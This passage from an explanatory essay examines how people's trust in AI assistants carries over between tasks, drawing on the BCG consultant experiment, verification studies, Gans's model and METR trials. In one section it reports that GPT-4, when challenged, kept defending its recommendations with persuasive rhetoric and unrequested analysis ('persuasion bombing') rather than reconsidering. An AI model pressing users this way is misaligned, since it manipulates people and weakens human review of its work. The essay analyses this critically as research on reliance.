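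According to BCG's own report on the experiment, *How People Create and Destroy Value with Generative AI* (2023), about 90% of participants did better at creative work with GPT-4, and those who left its output unedited did best. BCG concludes that people mistrust AI where it could help them most. Editing may have been a form of disuse, but the consultants chose how much to edit, so those who edited more may have differed in other ways. Some may also have edited because they thought the work should be their own, whatever they thought of GPT-4's draft.

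BCG reported a 40% gain in quality, and that figure still circulates, but the article published in 2026 gives a lower one. When Dell'Acqua and colleagues had shoe design specialists regrade all 18 answers, the gains were 36% without the overview and 39% with it. When design students graded only the creativity of the individual shoe ideas, the gains were 12% and 14%.

### The business case

The other consultants advised the chief executive of a fictional company, Kleding, which had separate brands for men, women and children. He wanted to know which brand to invest in to increase revenue. The consultants had up to an hour to study a spreadsheet of financial data and interviews with company insiders, and write a note of 500 to 750 words that recommended one brand and suggested ways to improve it. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews showed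 that a different brand was the right choice. GPT-4 tended to miss this, even when given both the interviews and the figures.

| Group | Consultants | Chose the right brand | Average time | Rating of the note (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 129 | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and overview | 125 | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

On average, consultants with GPT-4 chose the right brand 19 percentage points less often than those without it. The wording in the article's abstract is "19% less likely", but relative to the 84.5% rate without GPT-4 the drop is 23%, the figure BCG gives. The 95% ranges for the drop are wide, at roughly 4 to 24 points for GPT-4 alone and 14 to 35 points for GPT-4 with the overview.

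The consultants who received the overview did worst, even though, as BCG notes, it also covered the technology's limitations. BCG suggests that the training may have made them overconfident about using GPT-4. That is possible, but the experiment did not measure confidence, and the gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

Most consultants with GPT-4 still chose the right brand. If GPT-4 always recommended a wrong brand, and consultants who ignored its recommendation did as well as the group without AI, then about 16% of the GPT-4 group and 29% of the overview group must have followed it. These figures are rough because a consultant who noticed the clue in the interviews could have steered GPT-4 to the right answer.

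Lack of time does not explain the mistakes. Consultants in the overview group stopped after 26 minutes on average, with more than half an hour left, and BCG did not reward speed. They may have read the interviews less carefully because GPT-4 had already given them an answer. But GPT-4 also drafts text quickly, so they could have spent just as long on the interviews and saved time only on writing.

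### Persuasive notes with the wrong answer

Business students and BCG consultants who had not taken part rated how clear, coherent and persuasive each note was, without knowing which brand was right. Notes by consultants with GPT-4 scored 1 to 1.5 points higher than notes by those without it, even when the recommendation was wrong.

Without AI, wrong notes averaged 5.3 out of 10 and right ones 6.0. Adding the estimated benefit of GPT-4 raises the average for wrong notes to about 7. A reader who could judge only the quality of the argument would therefore have tended to prefer a wrong note written with GPT-4 to a right one written without it.

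The figure of 7 is uncertain by about 1.5 points, because only 20 consultants without AI chose the wrong brand. Those 20 may also have been less able than most, while the 85 who were wrong with GPT-4 probably included many who would have been right on their own. Part of the gap may therefore reflect differences in ability between the people who wrote the notes. Dell'Acqua and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting for each person's rating on the warm-up task.

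Choosing the brand was outside the frontier, but GPT-4 was good at the rest of the note, which was arguing for a choice and proposing improvements. Its good prose made the wrong choice more convincing, which is a wording effect. A real chief executive who received the note could have been misled without ever having used the assistant.

These ratings also cast some doubt on the size of the gains on the product task. If GPT-4 can make a wrong recommendation sound better, it may also have made ordinary product ideas sound better. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that correcting for spelling and grammar mistakes hardly changed the results, and they take the agreement between different sets of graders as strong evidence that AI writing did not fool them. But good writing can make an idea sound better than it is even when spelling is equally good, and every set of graders read the same text, so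 they could all have been misled in the same way. The smaller gain in the creativity of individual shoe ideas is consistent with some effect of presentation, though that measure covered only one of the 18 answers. The doubt matters less for the press release, where sounding good is much of the job.

### What the experiment does and does not show

Because access to GPT-4 was randomly assigned, the experiment shows that this access caused both the gains and the losses. It does not show how often such losses occur in consulting, because the researchers tested only one case outside the frontier. According to One Useful Thing, it was hard to find work that consultants could do and GPT-4 could not. The researchers chose a case that exploited GPT-4's blind spots so that it would give a wrong but convincing answer. The design did not force consultants to follow GPT-4, but many did.

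Harvard Business School attributes the mistakes to over-reliance. The drop in accuracy supports this, because the groups differed only in their access to the AI and, for some consultants, to the overview. But nobody asked the consultants how likely they thought GPT-4 was to be right. Some may have trusted it, while others may have doubted it but not wanted to spend another half-hour on the interviews.

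The experiment also cannot show that success inside the frontier caused over-reliance outside it. Each consultant worked on only one of the two sets of tasks. The business-case group did its warm-up without AI, so its first use of the assistant in the experiment was on the task that GPT-4 got wrong. The Great Reskill, a website, wrongly says that the consultants "had just spent hours watching it outperform them on everything else". The article itself encourages a similar reading when it says that such losses can arise "when AI systems perform exceptionally well on adjacent tasks". GPT-4 did perform well on the product questions, but a different group of consultants worked on those.

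Carry-over may still have played a part, because some consultants had used ChatGPT before the experiment. Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked about this, and adjusting for it barely changed the estimated harm from GPT-4. But this shows only that differences in experience between the groups do not explain the harm. If earlier successes had caused the harm, GPT-4 should have misled frequent users more often than newcomers. The published tables do not include that comparison, and it would be weak evidence anyway, because frequent users may differ from newcomers in skill and in how readily they trust machines.

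An earlier experiment by Dell'Acqua comes closer to showing that an AI's good record makes people less vigilant. According to One Useful Thing's summary, recruiters with a high-quality AI became lazy and careless. But they were doing only one kind of work, so the result is not evidence about other tasks.

### A design that would test for carry-over

The simplest test of carry-over would have been to have every consultant do both the shoe tasks, which GPT-4 did well, and the case, which it got wrong, in random order. If trust carried over from the shoe tasks, consultants who had already used GPT-4 on them would make more wrong recommendations on the case than those who started with it. Comparing the two orders in the group without AI would show how much of the difference came from tiredness or practice. With about 500 AI users, half in each order, this design would have had an 80% chance of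 detecting a difference of roughly 12 percentage points.

Such a design could not separate the effect of seeing the assistant succeed from the effect of getting used to it. A stricter test would have everyone use an assistant on the shoe questions, and would vary both how well it did on them and whether it was right about the brand, as in this table.

| Group | Assistant on the shoe questions | Assistant on the business case |
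|---|---|---|
| A | Strong | Recommends a wrong brand |
| B | Weak | Recommends a wrong brand |
| C | Strong | Recommends the right brand |
| D | Weak | Recommends the right brand |
| E | None | None |

The participants would have to see grades for the assistant's shoe answers, because people can mistake a dull list of ideas for a good one. Before starting the case, they would estimate the assistant's chance of choosing the right brand. The difference in estimates between people who had seen the strong assistant and people who had seen the weak one would measure how much trust carried over.

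Their final recommendations would then show whether it affected reliance. If more people chose the wrong brand in group A than in group B, success on the shoe would have led to misuse. If more people rejected the right brand in group D than in group C, failure on the shoe would have led to disuse. Group E would show how well people did alone. Comparing only groups A and B would not show whether carry-over did more harm than good, because the same extra trust helps whenever the assistant is right.

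This test would need many more people than the original. Detecting a difference between 70% and 60% correct answers takes about 350 people per group, and detecting one between 65% and 60% takes about 1,500. The effect could easily be that small, since one task changed expectations of the next only a little in the three-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues. Consultants' time is expensive, so a shorter version with less specialised workers would be more practical, though these workers might check the assistant's work less carefully than people whose bonuses depended on it.

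A later experiment at the firm came closer to this form. Each of 480 consultants did two of three short data-science tasks, such as writing code to merge and clean datasets (BCG, 2024). If the task order was random, the results could show whether a good or bad experience on one task changed how people used the AI on the next. BCG was instead studying whether AI lets people do work beyond their existing skills.

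### Other experiments with mixed results

Dell'Acqua and colleagues summarise *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, a 2024 paper by Otis and colleagues on an experiment with small-business owners in Kenya. Access to AI advice made no difference to the owners' results on average, because high performers benefited while low performers tended to do worse when they followed the advice.

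One possible reason is that successful owners were better at telling which advice to ignore. Their trust would then have matched the quality of each answer more closely, even if they trusted the AI no more or less overall. But struggling owners may have asked about harder problems, or lacked the money to carry out sound advice. As the summary describes it, the experiment groups people by performance but does not group questions by type, so it does not show whether good advice on one subject led owners to accept bad advice on another.

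Choi and Schwarcz found the reverse in an experiment with law exams, where the weakest students gained enormously from AI and the strongest did worse with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI helped mainly the less skilled customer-support workers, with almost no gains for the most skilled. These results suggest that the frontier, as Dell'Acqua and colleagues define it, depends partly on the user, so the same law exam can be inside it for a weak student and outside it for a strong one. A strong student would therefore be unwise to adopt a weaker classmate's confidence in the assistant, even if that confidence is justified for the classmate.

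The consultants' results also fit a broader pattern. According to Dell'Acqua and colleagues, earlier work, including a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, finds that AI tends to help more with creating content than with making decisions. The product task was mostly creation, and the case depended on one decision, so the experiment cannot show whether GPT-4 did harm because it was weak at that particular case or because people use AI badly when making decisions.

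If the pattern is reliable, it gives users a simple rule for carrying trust between tasks. An assistant's good press releases would be fair evidence that it can write the next memo well, but poor evidence that it can choose which brand to back. The rule could only be a rough guide, because the studies behind it used older systems and because someone still has to decide whether to approve the memo.

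Newer models also do some parts of a job well and other parts badly. One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, from December 2025, describes a test in which GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated 12 systematic reviews of medical research in two days, work that would have taken people about 12 years. It was more accurate than human reviewers, but it could not open supplementary files or email researchers to ask for unpublished data. These gaps are less dangerous than the one in the business case, because the person running the review can know in advance that the AI can't send emails, while the consultants had no warning that GPT-4 would misjudge the brands.

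### Whether current models solve the case

Nobody appears to have published a test of current models on the Kleding case. An outsider would need the interviews and spreadsheet mentioned in the instructions, which the article's appendix reprints. A reader of One Useful Thing asked in the comments where to find both files.

Today's models would probably do much better on this case than GPT-4 did. It required reading a few interviews closely and noticing that they changed the meaning of some figures, and models have improved greatly at analysing documents since 2023. Some consultants may have got the right answer from GPT-4 with careful prompting. But this is a guess, and the case is harder than an ordinary question about a spreadsheet because its wrong answer was meant to look complete.

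The nearest published test seems to be Mercor's *Best AI models for management consulting agents*, which ranks models on tasks written with consultants from several firms, including BCG. The tasks combine client data, market segments and financial figures, and a rubric checks for exact numbers. A model could score well on such a test by calculating correctly, yet miss a remark in an interview that makes the calculation irrelevant.

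Even a perfect score on the case would apply only to that case. Because the frontier moves, a consultant who learned in 2023 not to use AI for brand strategy may now be refusing useful help. She would also be wrong to conclude that other difficult analysis is now safe to give to AI, since even the best models still score low on GDPx.

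## When people check the assistant's answer

The consultants who used GPT-4 on the business case stopped with about half an hour left, and another look at the interviews might have corrected a wrong recommendation. Trust in an assistant does harm or good by affecting whether people accept an answer or spend time checking it.

### The cost of checking and the cost of a mistake

Suppose the assistant has drafted the web designer's letter to her landlord, and that a mistake in it would cost her £200 of her deposit. Ringing a tenants' advice line would take time that she values at £30, and would reveal any mistake before she sent the letter. Let *p* be the chance that the letter is right, *L* the loss from an error and *c* the cost of a check that catches it. Sending the letter unchecked costs (1 − *p*) × *L* on average, while checking costs *c* every time. Checking therefore pays when:

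(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

If the assistant gets 60 in 100 tenancy questions right, an unchecked letter costs her 0.4 × £200, or £80, on average, so she should ring. But if its work on her scripts has led her to expect 90 in 100, she puts the average cost at only £20 and sends the letter. Her only mistake is the value of *p*, but because of it each letter costs her £80 on average instead of £30.

The two options cost the same when *p* is 1 − *c*/*L*, which is 0.85 here. Carry-over changes her decision only if it moves her belief across that threshold. If one task raises her expectation for the next by about 5 points, as the random order did in the three-task experiment, a rise from 60 to 65 doesn't change her decision. A rise from 82 to 87 stops her checking and costs the full £50, because the loss depends on the assistant's true success rate and not on how far her belief moved. A small average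 carry-over could therefore harm a few people a lot and leave the rest unharmed.

Too little trust costs less than too much in this example. If the assistant were right every time and she still rang the advice line, she would waste £30. If it were wrong every time and she never rang, she would lose £170 more than she needed to. Too much trust can cost less when checks are expensive and mistakes are cheap.

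Real checks catch only a share *q* of errors, so a check is worth making when (1 − *p*) × *q* × *L* > *c*. At the true rate of 60 in 100, the phone call is worth making only if it would catch at least 37.5% of the mistakes. A check can also persuade someone to drop a right answer.

### Belief in the AI and confidence in oneself

In the three-task experiment, participants could hand a question to the assistant but could not check its answer first. Biswas and colleagues found that participants were more likely to hand over a question when their latest estimate of the assistant's accuracy was higher (a log-odds coefficient of +1.92) and less likely when they were more confident in doing the task themselves (−1.54). Both variables were on a scale from 0 to 1.

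By these figures, someone who would otherwise hand over half of the questions would hand over about 55% with 10 more points of belief in the AI, or about 46% with 10 more points of self-confidence. A 5-point carry-over in belief would raise the share by only about 2 percentage points. That is much smaller than the 11-point drop in reliance in the crop experiment, so an earlier task may also affect reliance in ways that don't depend on beliefs about accuracy.

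Biswas and colleagues conclude that belief in the AI is the main influence on delegation, but their coefficients give this little support, since chance could produce a gap about as large as the one between 1.92 and 1.54. *Co-audit* (2023), a paper on tools for checking AI output, cites studies of older, non-generative systems in which self-confidence may have mattered more than confidence in the AI. It seems safest to say that both kinds of confidence matter.

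The effect of self-confidence was clearer once the analysis held belief in the AI constant. Alone, its coefficient was −1.12, and on the first question of each task, before any feedback, it was −0.23 and not clearly different from zero. One likely reason is that people who felt able to do a task also expected the AI to do it well. Self-confidence led them to keep the question and belief in the AI led them to hand it over, so each effect hid part of the other.

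Even among people who gave the assistant the same chance of being right, the odds of handing over a visual question were about three times the odds for a grammar sentence. Belief that the assistant would be right had its strongest effect on grammar (a coefficient of 2.10, compared with about 1.42 for travel and 1.18 for visual questions). Biswas and colleagues suggest that people were already handing over so many visual questions that stronger belief could add few more. They also think grammar may have felt more manageable, which would make doing it themselves a real alternative.

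The experiment didn't randomly vary belief or self-confidence, so people who like using AI may have both rated it highly and used it more. The relationship with belief hardly changed after Biswas and colleagues adjusted for general readiness to trust automation, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation.

### Scrutiny at work

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI for knowledge work. The participants described 936 tasks and said whether they had thought critically during each one, after seeing examples of critical thinking such as checking the tone of an email or the accuracy of some code.

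People reported less critical thinking on tasks where they had more confidence in the AI, and more on tasks where they had more confidence in themselves. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026), which summarises the survey's results, adds that confidence in one's ability to evaluate the AI's output went with more critical thinking. Under the checking rule, a person who can judge an answer quickly has a lower *c*, so she should check more often. But people confident in their own skills tended to say that critical thinking took more effort with AI, especially when evaluating and applying its answers. They may have found each check easy but done more of them.

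General trust in AI did not predict critical thinking once the analysis included confidence in the AI on the particular task. But trust carried over from one task to another could still make people less critical by raising their confidence in the assistant on the new task. That effect would appear in the analysis as an effect of confidence on the task, not of general trust.

These are also people's own accounts of what they did, and the direction of cause is uncertain. Someone who examined an answer closely and found mistakes would have had less confidence in the AI as a result of thinking critically. Critical thinking in the survey also included setting goals and refining prompts, so a person could have done a good deal of it without checking any facts.

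Participants' reasons for not scrutinising output fit the checking rule fairly well. Time pressure makes checking more burdensome, and so does working in an unfamiliar field, where participants found it hard to improve the AI's answers. People also scrutinised less when the task was routine or the stakes were low. Lee and colleagues worry that this could weaken people's ability to solve problems independently in the long run, but skipping a check on a single task may be sensible if a mistake would do little harm. The one reason the rule does not cover is lack of awareness, since a person who never thinks of checking isn't weighing whether it is worth the effort.

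### Checking a chatbot by web search

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, a warm or neutral chatbot was wrong on three of six factual questions. The experiment also recorded whether people checked the answers. Each page had a button that opened a Google search for the question, and participants could use any other source. They had agreed to install a browser extension that logged the pages they visited.

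Of 199 people, 82 visited at least one ordinary website for all six questions and 63 for none, so only 54 checked some answers and not others. Yazan and colleagues conclude that checking depends mainly on the person. However, the checking rule would produce much the same pattern, because the six questions had similar stakes and were about equally easy to look up. Anyone whose opinion of the chatbot stayed on one side of the break-even point would check every answer or none.

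People were no more likely to check the answer on an ordinary website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right (*p* = 0.92). They checked more often when they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, but that belief also led them to reject right answers.

People who trusted chatbots more checked less. The published coefficient implies that, averaged over participants, someone whose trust was one standard deviation above average (about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale) had a little under half the usual odds of visiting an ordinary website. But Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the questions, so some people may have looked things up, found that the chatbot was wrong and then reported less trust. That would make trust seem to affect checking more than it did.

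One participant wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it," evidently taking everyday use of a chatbot as a reason to believe it on obscure facts. This hints at carry-over, but it is only one comment, and the experiment did not test whether such reasoning was common.

Checking ordinary websites did not make people more accurate. The design of the questions may explain this, because the chatbot's wrong answer was always one that search results also commonly gave. For example, when asked what year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, the chatbot answered 2000, the year Estonia established a legal basis for access. The researchers' answer was 2009, when France recognised it as a right. Someone who found a page mentioning Estonia could easily have stopped there, believing that two sources agreed. In terms of the rule, *q* was low. Checking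 would probably help more with a question such as the date of a public holiday.

People who generally consulted other AI sources were more accurate than people who did not, and Yazan and colleagues recommend consulting them as a way of checking. But people were no more accurate on the questions where they used other AI sources more than they usually did. Other traits of people who compare several AI tools may therefore explain their higher accuracy.

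*Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) developed a questionnaire that measures, among other things, how much people verify AI output. High scorers checked more often, used a wider range of methods and were more accurate at fact-checking. They also used AI more often, so heavy use doesn't necessarily make people careless.

Yazan and colleagues summarise studies that show both benefits and risks of searching. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues on medical questions, web search reduced blind agreement with an AI and improved accuracy, though people with the AI still did worse overall than people without it. Aslett and colleagues found that searching online to evaluate false or misleading news articles made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate them as true.

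Participants in the six-question experiment also had little at stake, earning £0.10 for each right answer. Under the checking rule, hardly any search is worth making for that sum. The 82 who searched every time may have done so because they wanted to do the job properly or because they knew the extension was recording them. People who refuse to install such software were missing from the sample.

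### Challenging the assistant

The easiest check seems to be to ask the assistant whether it is sure. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted chatbots more were more likely to ask follow-up questions of the chatbot that had given them the answer. Participants were slightly more often right on questions where they exchanged more messages with it than they usually did.

Management consultants had a worse experience. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg, Hila Lifshitz and others that MIT Sloan describes, examined what happened when consultants questioned a language model's business recommendations. The study involved 244 BCG consultants, according to Stackpole (2026) in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*. The same number had access to GPT-4 for the business case in Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment, so the study very probably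 draws on those consultants' conversations.

When consultants challenged an analysis, the model produced more arguments for the same conclusion instead of reconsidering it, appealing to logic, credibility and emotion. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that it also produced large amounts of unrequested data and analysis, which could overwhelm consultants and lead them to override their own judgment. Stackpole's article calls this "persuasion bombing". Lifshitz told MIT Sloan that it compromises the idea of keeping a "human in the loop", meaning a person who reviews the AI's work before anyone acts on it.

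That conclusion is too broad. The consultants asked GPT-4 to judge its own answer, but a reviewer can also check an answer against the evidence, as the consultants could have done with the interviews. Showing that a model argued back doesn't show how many people changed their minds because of it. The consultants with GPT-4 did choose the right brand less often, but some of them may have accepted its first answer without challenging it.

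Challenging an answer helps a user check it only if the assistant responds differently when it is wrong. Suppose 60% of its answers are right, and it defends 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. When it defends an answer, the chance that the answer is right rises only from 60% to 61%. A long, well-written defence may raise the user's confidence much more than that, and it takes time to read. Challenging an assistant that always backed down would be just as uninformative, so newer models that argue less are not necessarily easier to check this way.

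### Why trust earned on code matters for advice

The designer can check some of her four tasks much more easily than others. Biswas and colleagues list coding, grammar, mathematics and filling in forms among the tasks where users quickly learn whether the AI was right. The table uses invented costs and assumes that a mistake on any of the four tasks would cost her £200.

| Task | Check | Cost of the check | Belief above which she should skip it |
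|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired script | Run it | £1 | 99.5% |
| Holiday date | Look at an official calendar | £2 | 99% |
| Budget total | Add it up again | £5 | 97.5% |
| Tenancy letter | Ring an advice line | £30 | 85% |

If she expects the assistant to be right 90% of the time on everything, she should still run the script, look up the date and redo the sum. The only check she skips is the one on the tenancy letter. Her trust hardly affects the tasks that led her to trust the assistant, because checking them takes so little effort that she would do it anyway. It does affect the tenancy letter, where she has the least evidence that her trust is justified.

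Advice is also harder to check than a script because it contains many separate claims. The letter might cite a rule about deposits, a deadline and a definition of ordinary wear, and she would have to verify each one. Running a script tests most of its parts at once, although a script that runs can still give a wrong result.

People seem to lower their standards as checking takes more work. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2023) cites research by Ackerman in which people who had spent longer on a reasoning problem were willing to give an answer they were less confident in. This is partly consistent with the rule, since a higher *c* lowers the belief at which it makes sense to stop. If checking the letter cost £80 instead of £30, the break-even point would fall from 85% to 60%.

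For the same reason, misplaced trust does no damage through skipped checks when a check is so expensive that she should skip it anyway. If she thinks the answer is 90% likely to be right and the true figure is 60%, she wrongly skips the check only when it costs between £20 and £80. Above £80, she should skip it even with accurate beliefs, but misplaced trust can still affect whether she uses the advice at all. Suppose her only check is a solicitor who charges £150, and she could settle with the landlord for £60 less than her full deposit. She should settle, because sending the unchecked letter would cost her £80 on average. If she thinks it would cost only £20, she sends it.

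Assistants may do best at tasks that are easy to check, since training works best where a program can easily mark the results. A person who learns about an assistant mostly from answers she can easily check may therefore be seeing it at its best. If she knows that AI is usually good at code, she can allow for this, but a newcomer probably won't.

Quick checks should also limit the harm from too little trust. In the earlier example, a wrong budget total led the designer to spend two hours on a bug herself. Asking the assistant and running its repair would have taken a couple of minutes. Even if she thought the repair had only a 10% chance of working, trying it would have saved her an average of 12 minutes of work, so avoiding the assistant was a mistake.

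## Why experience often fails to correct misplaced trust

If the web designer expects too much of the assistant's tenancy advice, asking more tenancy questions should correct her expectations, provided she keeps asking and learns how the answers turned out. Often she does neither. The model behind the assistant may also change, and people are poor judges of how much an assistant has helped them.

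### Mistakes that never come to light

In the three-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants saw the right answer after every question and still revised their beliefs at only about half the benchmark speed. The designer gets less feedback on tenancy advice, since she may never find out that a letter cited the wrong rule.

Suppose she discovers only a share *d* of the assistant's mistakes and counts every other answer as right. If its true success rate is *s*, the rate she sees is:

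apparent success rate = 1 − *d* × (1 − *s*)

If an assistant gets 60 in 100 tenancy questions right and a user discovers only a quarter of its mistakes, it appears to her to get 90 in 100 right. Its code repairs would seem equally reliable if 90 in 100 succeeded and she saw every failure. Sending more tenancy letters would only make her surer of the wrong figure. She would learn more by having an adviser check ten letters than by sending a hundred.

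Experience can also lead her to trust the assistant too little. If she puts facts from it on clients' websites, clients will write to complain about the wrong ones but will rarely write to confirm the right ones. Judging only by their feedback, she would think the assistant was nearly always wrong.

Sometimes the consequences of misplaced trust affect someone else. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* describes research by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard, who found that developers produced 30% more code with AI, with no statistically significant increase in completed software. The average review of a set of changes took 10.48 days, up from 7.03, and reviewers left 35% more comments. A developer sees the code appear quickly, while much of the extra work falls on colleagues. The comments eventually reach the developer, though, and the article does not report what developers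 believed about their own productivity.

### Giving up after an early failure

Suppose an assistant is right 70% of the time on some task, and each answer is independent of the others. The chance of three right answers in a row is 0.7³, or 34%, so 66% of users see at least one failure in their first three tries. If they give up at the first failure, the success rate they have seen is 0, a half or two thirds, and averages about 31%. They never learn that the true rate is 70%. The other 34% have seen only successes and may expect too much, but they keep using the assistant, so they may still learn the true rate.

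Jerker Denrell and James March described this bias in 2001 and called it the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too.

Even careful users can give up too early, after a single failure. Suppose the assistant is worth using only if it is right more than half the time, and the designer starts out expecting 60 in 100, as firmly as in the earlier worked example. Under the Beta–Binomial model, her expectation drops below 50 as soon as she has seen more failures than successes. If the assistant is right 70% of the time, the chance that this ever happens is 0.3/0.7, or 43%. Most users who stop for this reason do so after their first try. They have weighed the evidence correctly but ignored the value of information, since a few more tries would take little effort and could bring years of benefit.

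Carry-over can make her give up on a task she has never tried. When four fifths of a change in belief should carry over, one wrong budget total lowers her expectation for other tasks by 10 points. If she expected the assistant to succeed 55 times in 100 on a task, she now expects 45 and won't bring it to the assistant, so she can't learn from experience whether the lower expectation is right. The same thing can happen in Dreyfuss and Raux's model of human projection.

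### Knowledge as scattered points

Joshua Gans's *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* analyses this problem for an assistant with uneven abilities. It places all tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together. The right answer varies along the line as a Brownian motion, a random path on which answers to distant tasks tend to differ more than answers to neighbouring ones. The assistant knows the right answer only at randomly scattered points, with an average of λ per unit of length.

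For a task between two known points, the assistant makes the best available guess by drawing a straight line between their answers. If the task lies at distances *a* and *b* from the two points, the expected squared error is *ab*/(*a* + *b*). This error is 0.5 in the middle of a gap of length 2 and 2 in the middle of a gap of length 8.

Users don't know where the points are. Gans sets the value of using the assistant on a task at 1 − error/*q*, where *q* is the error at which a user would do just as well without it. The average error over all tasks is 1/(3λ), so someone who can't tell which tasks the assistant does well should use it only if *q* is at least 1/(3λ).

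The gaps a user typically encounters in an assistant's knowledge are wider than the average gap. Gans compares this knowledge to a bridge with two spans, 2 and 8 metres long. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the walk across is on the longer one, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. When the points of knowledge are scattered at random, the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap. Adding more points shortens the gaps but doesn't change this ratio.

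A test that takes one question from each gap would therefore show half the error that users experience. Gans infers that a company relying on such a test may adopt an assistant that makes its employees' work worse, and that the employees then retreat to a few uses they consider safe. But the doubling depends on tasks being spread evenly along the line. Users ask most often about common subjects, which usually have the most training text, so the gaps they meet may be narrower than in Gans's model.

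Users could avoid the gaps if they learned where the assistant was reliable. Gans considers a user who assumes that the assistant is similarly reliable on similar tasks and always tests it where she is least sure. After *t* tests, her greatest remaining uncertainty is at most proportional to γ/*t*, where γ is the most that *t* tests could reveal about the assistant's reliability. The more ways tasks can differ, the faster γ grows and the more slowly this limit falls. With a common measure of similarity (a Matérn function with smoothness 1.5), halving the limit takes about 2.5 times as many tests if tasks differ in one respect, but 20 times as many if they differ in ten.

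Gans calls this a "speed limit" on learning, but the formula sets an upper limit on the uncertainty that remains. Such a user therefore learns at least this fast, and may learn faster. The stronger reason to expect slow learning is that few people deliberately test an assistant where they trust it least.

Gans's cautious user relies on the assistant only where even a pessimistic estimate of its error is acceptable. She gets feedback only on those tasks and draws conclusions only about tasks close to them. If a new version improves on tasks far from any she has tried, she sees the same results she would have seen without the improvement, so her beliefs and choices stay the same. The improvement doesn't benefit her until she tries something unfamiliar. Gans calls this the "abstention trap".

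Carry-over can help her escape this trap. If the new version does surprisingly well on a task she already gives it, she expects it to do better on similar tasks too, and some of them may now seem safe enough to try. Generalizing more widely makes her less likely to stay trapped, but it also leads her to trust the assistant with tasks it does badly.

The trap rests on strong assumptions. Gans assumes that an update never makes any task worse, so users avoid improved tasks only because they don't know about the improvement. Real updates can make some tasks worse, as GPT-6.2 Sol's lower coding score showed, and caution is then partly justified. He also assumes that the user never hears from a colleague or the news that the assistant has improved. The paper contains no data on real users, so it shows how the trap could arise but not how many people are in it.

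### Several models under one name

Past results are a good guide only while the assistant stays the same. A person who has used Claude or ChatGPT for two years has used several models under one name, and may use more than one in a day. Anthropic's safeguards pass some questions to weaker models, and when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing automatically between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the switching mechanism failed for part of the launch day, which made GPT-5 seem less capable than it was.

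A switch like this can be hard to notice, and Gans's paper suggests why. It treats reasoning as a second, independent estimate of the answer. If the fast mode's expected error is *v* and the second estimate's is *e*, the combined error is *ve*/(*v* + *e*). When *e* is 1, reasoning reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.09 on an easy task and from 4 to 0.8 on a hard one. Someone who compared the two modes on easy tasks would see almost no difference, and might then give a hard task to the fast mode and expect results as good as the slow mode's.

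New versions can also differ a good deal from old ones. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, gave people eight hours to speed up a program for training a model, and randomly assigned them one of two Claude models. According to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. A user who had learned how long such work took with Opus 4.6 would set aside nearly twice the time she needed with Fable 5. This pilot covered only one task, so it can't show whether the newer model helped equally with other work.

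Long experience can make such changes harder to notice. Suppose the designer has seen 90 of 100 scripts run and expects 89 of the next 100 to run. An update then lowers the true rate to 70 in 100. If she doesn't know about the update and treats all the results as one record, 14 successes in the next 20 scripts lower her expectation only to 86. A newcomer who started at 60 and saw the same 20 scripts would expect 68, which is closer to the truth. If the designer knows the model has changed, she should give her old record less weight, but not ignore it, since successive versions have much in common.

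### Misjudging the time saved

People can also be wrong about whether the assistant helped them, even when the work turned out well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant.

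| Estimate | Effect of AI on the time taken |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecasts before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimates after the trial | 20% shorter |
| Economists' forecasts | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts' forecasts | 38% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

The developers were fairly good at predicting how long tasks would take. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. But they misjudged the difference that AI made, perhaps because they did each task only once and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which they could have mistaken for speed. Screen recordings showed that when they used AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, reviewing output, waiting or doing nothing visible.

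Developers who were allowed to use AI could also choose not to, so anyone who knew which tasks it slowed down could have avoided most of the lost time. In the recordings, though, developers used it on about 84% of the tasks where it was allowed. A few said that taking part in the study had made them use it too much, but they slowed down about as much as the others.

The trial was small, and the 95% range for the slowdown was 2% to 39%. It covered large, mature projects that the developers knew very well. Tools have also improved. In a second trial, which METR began in August 2025, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for ten of the original developers and 4% less for 47 new ones, though the ranges for both estimates still include a slowdown of up to 9%. If the 18% is roughly right, a developer who correctly concluded in the spring that AI slowed her down would have been wrong to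 still believe it by the winter.

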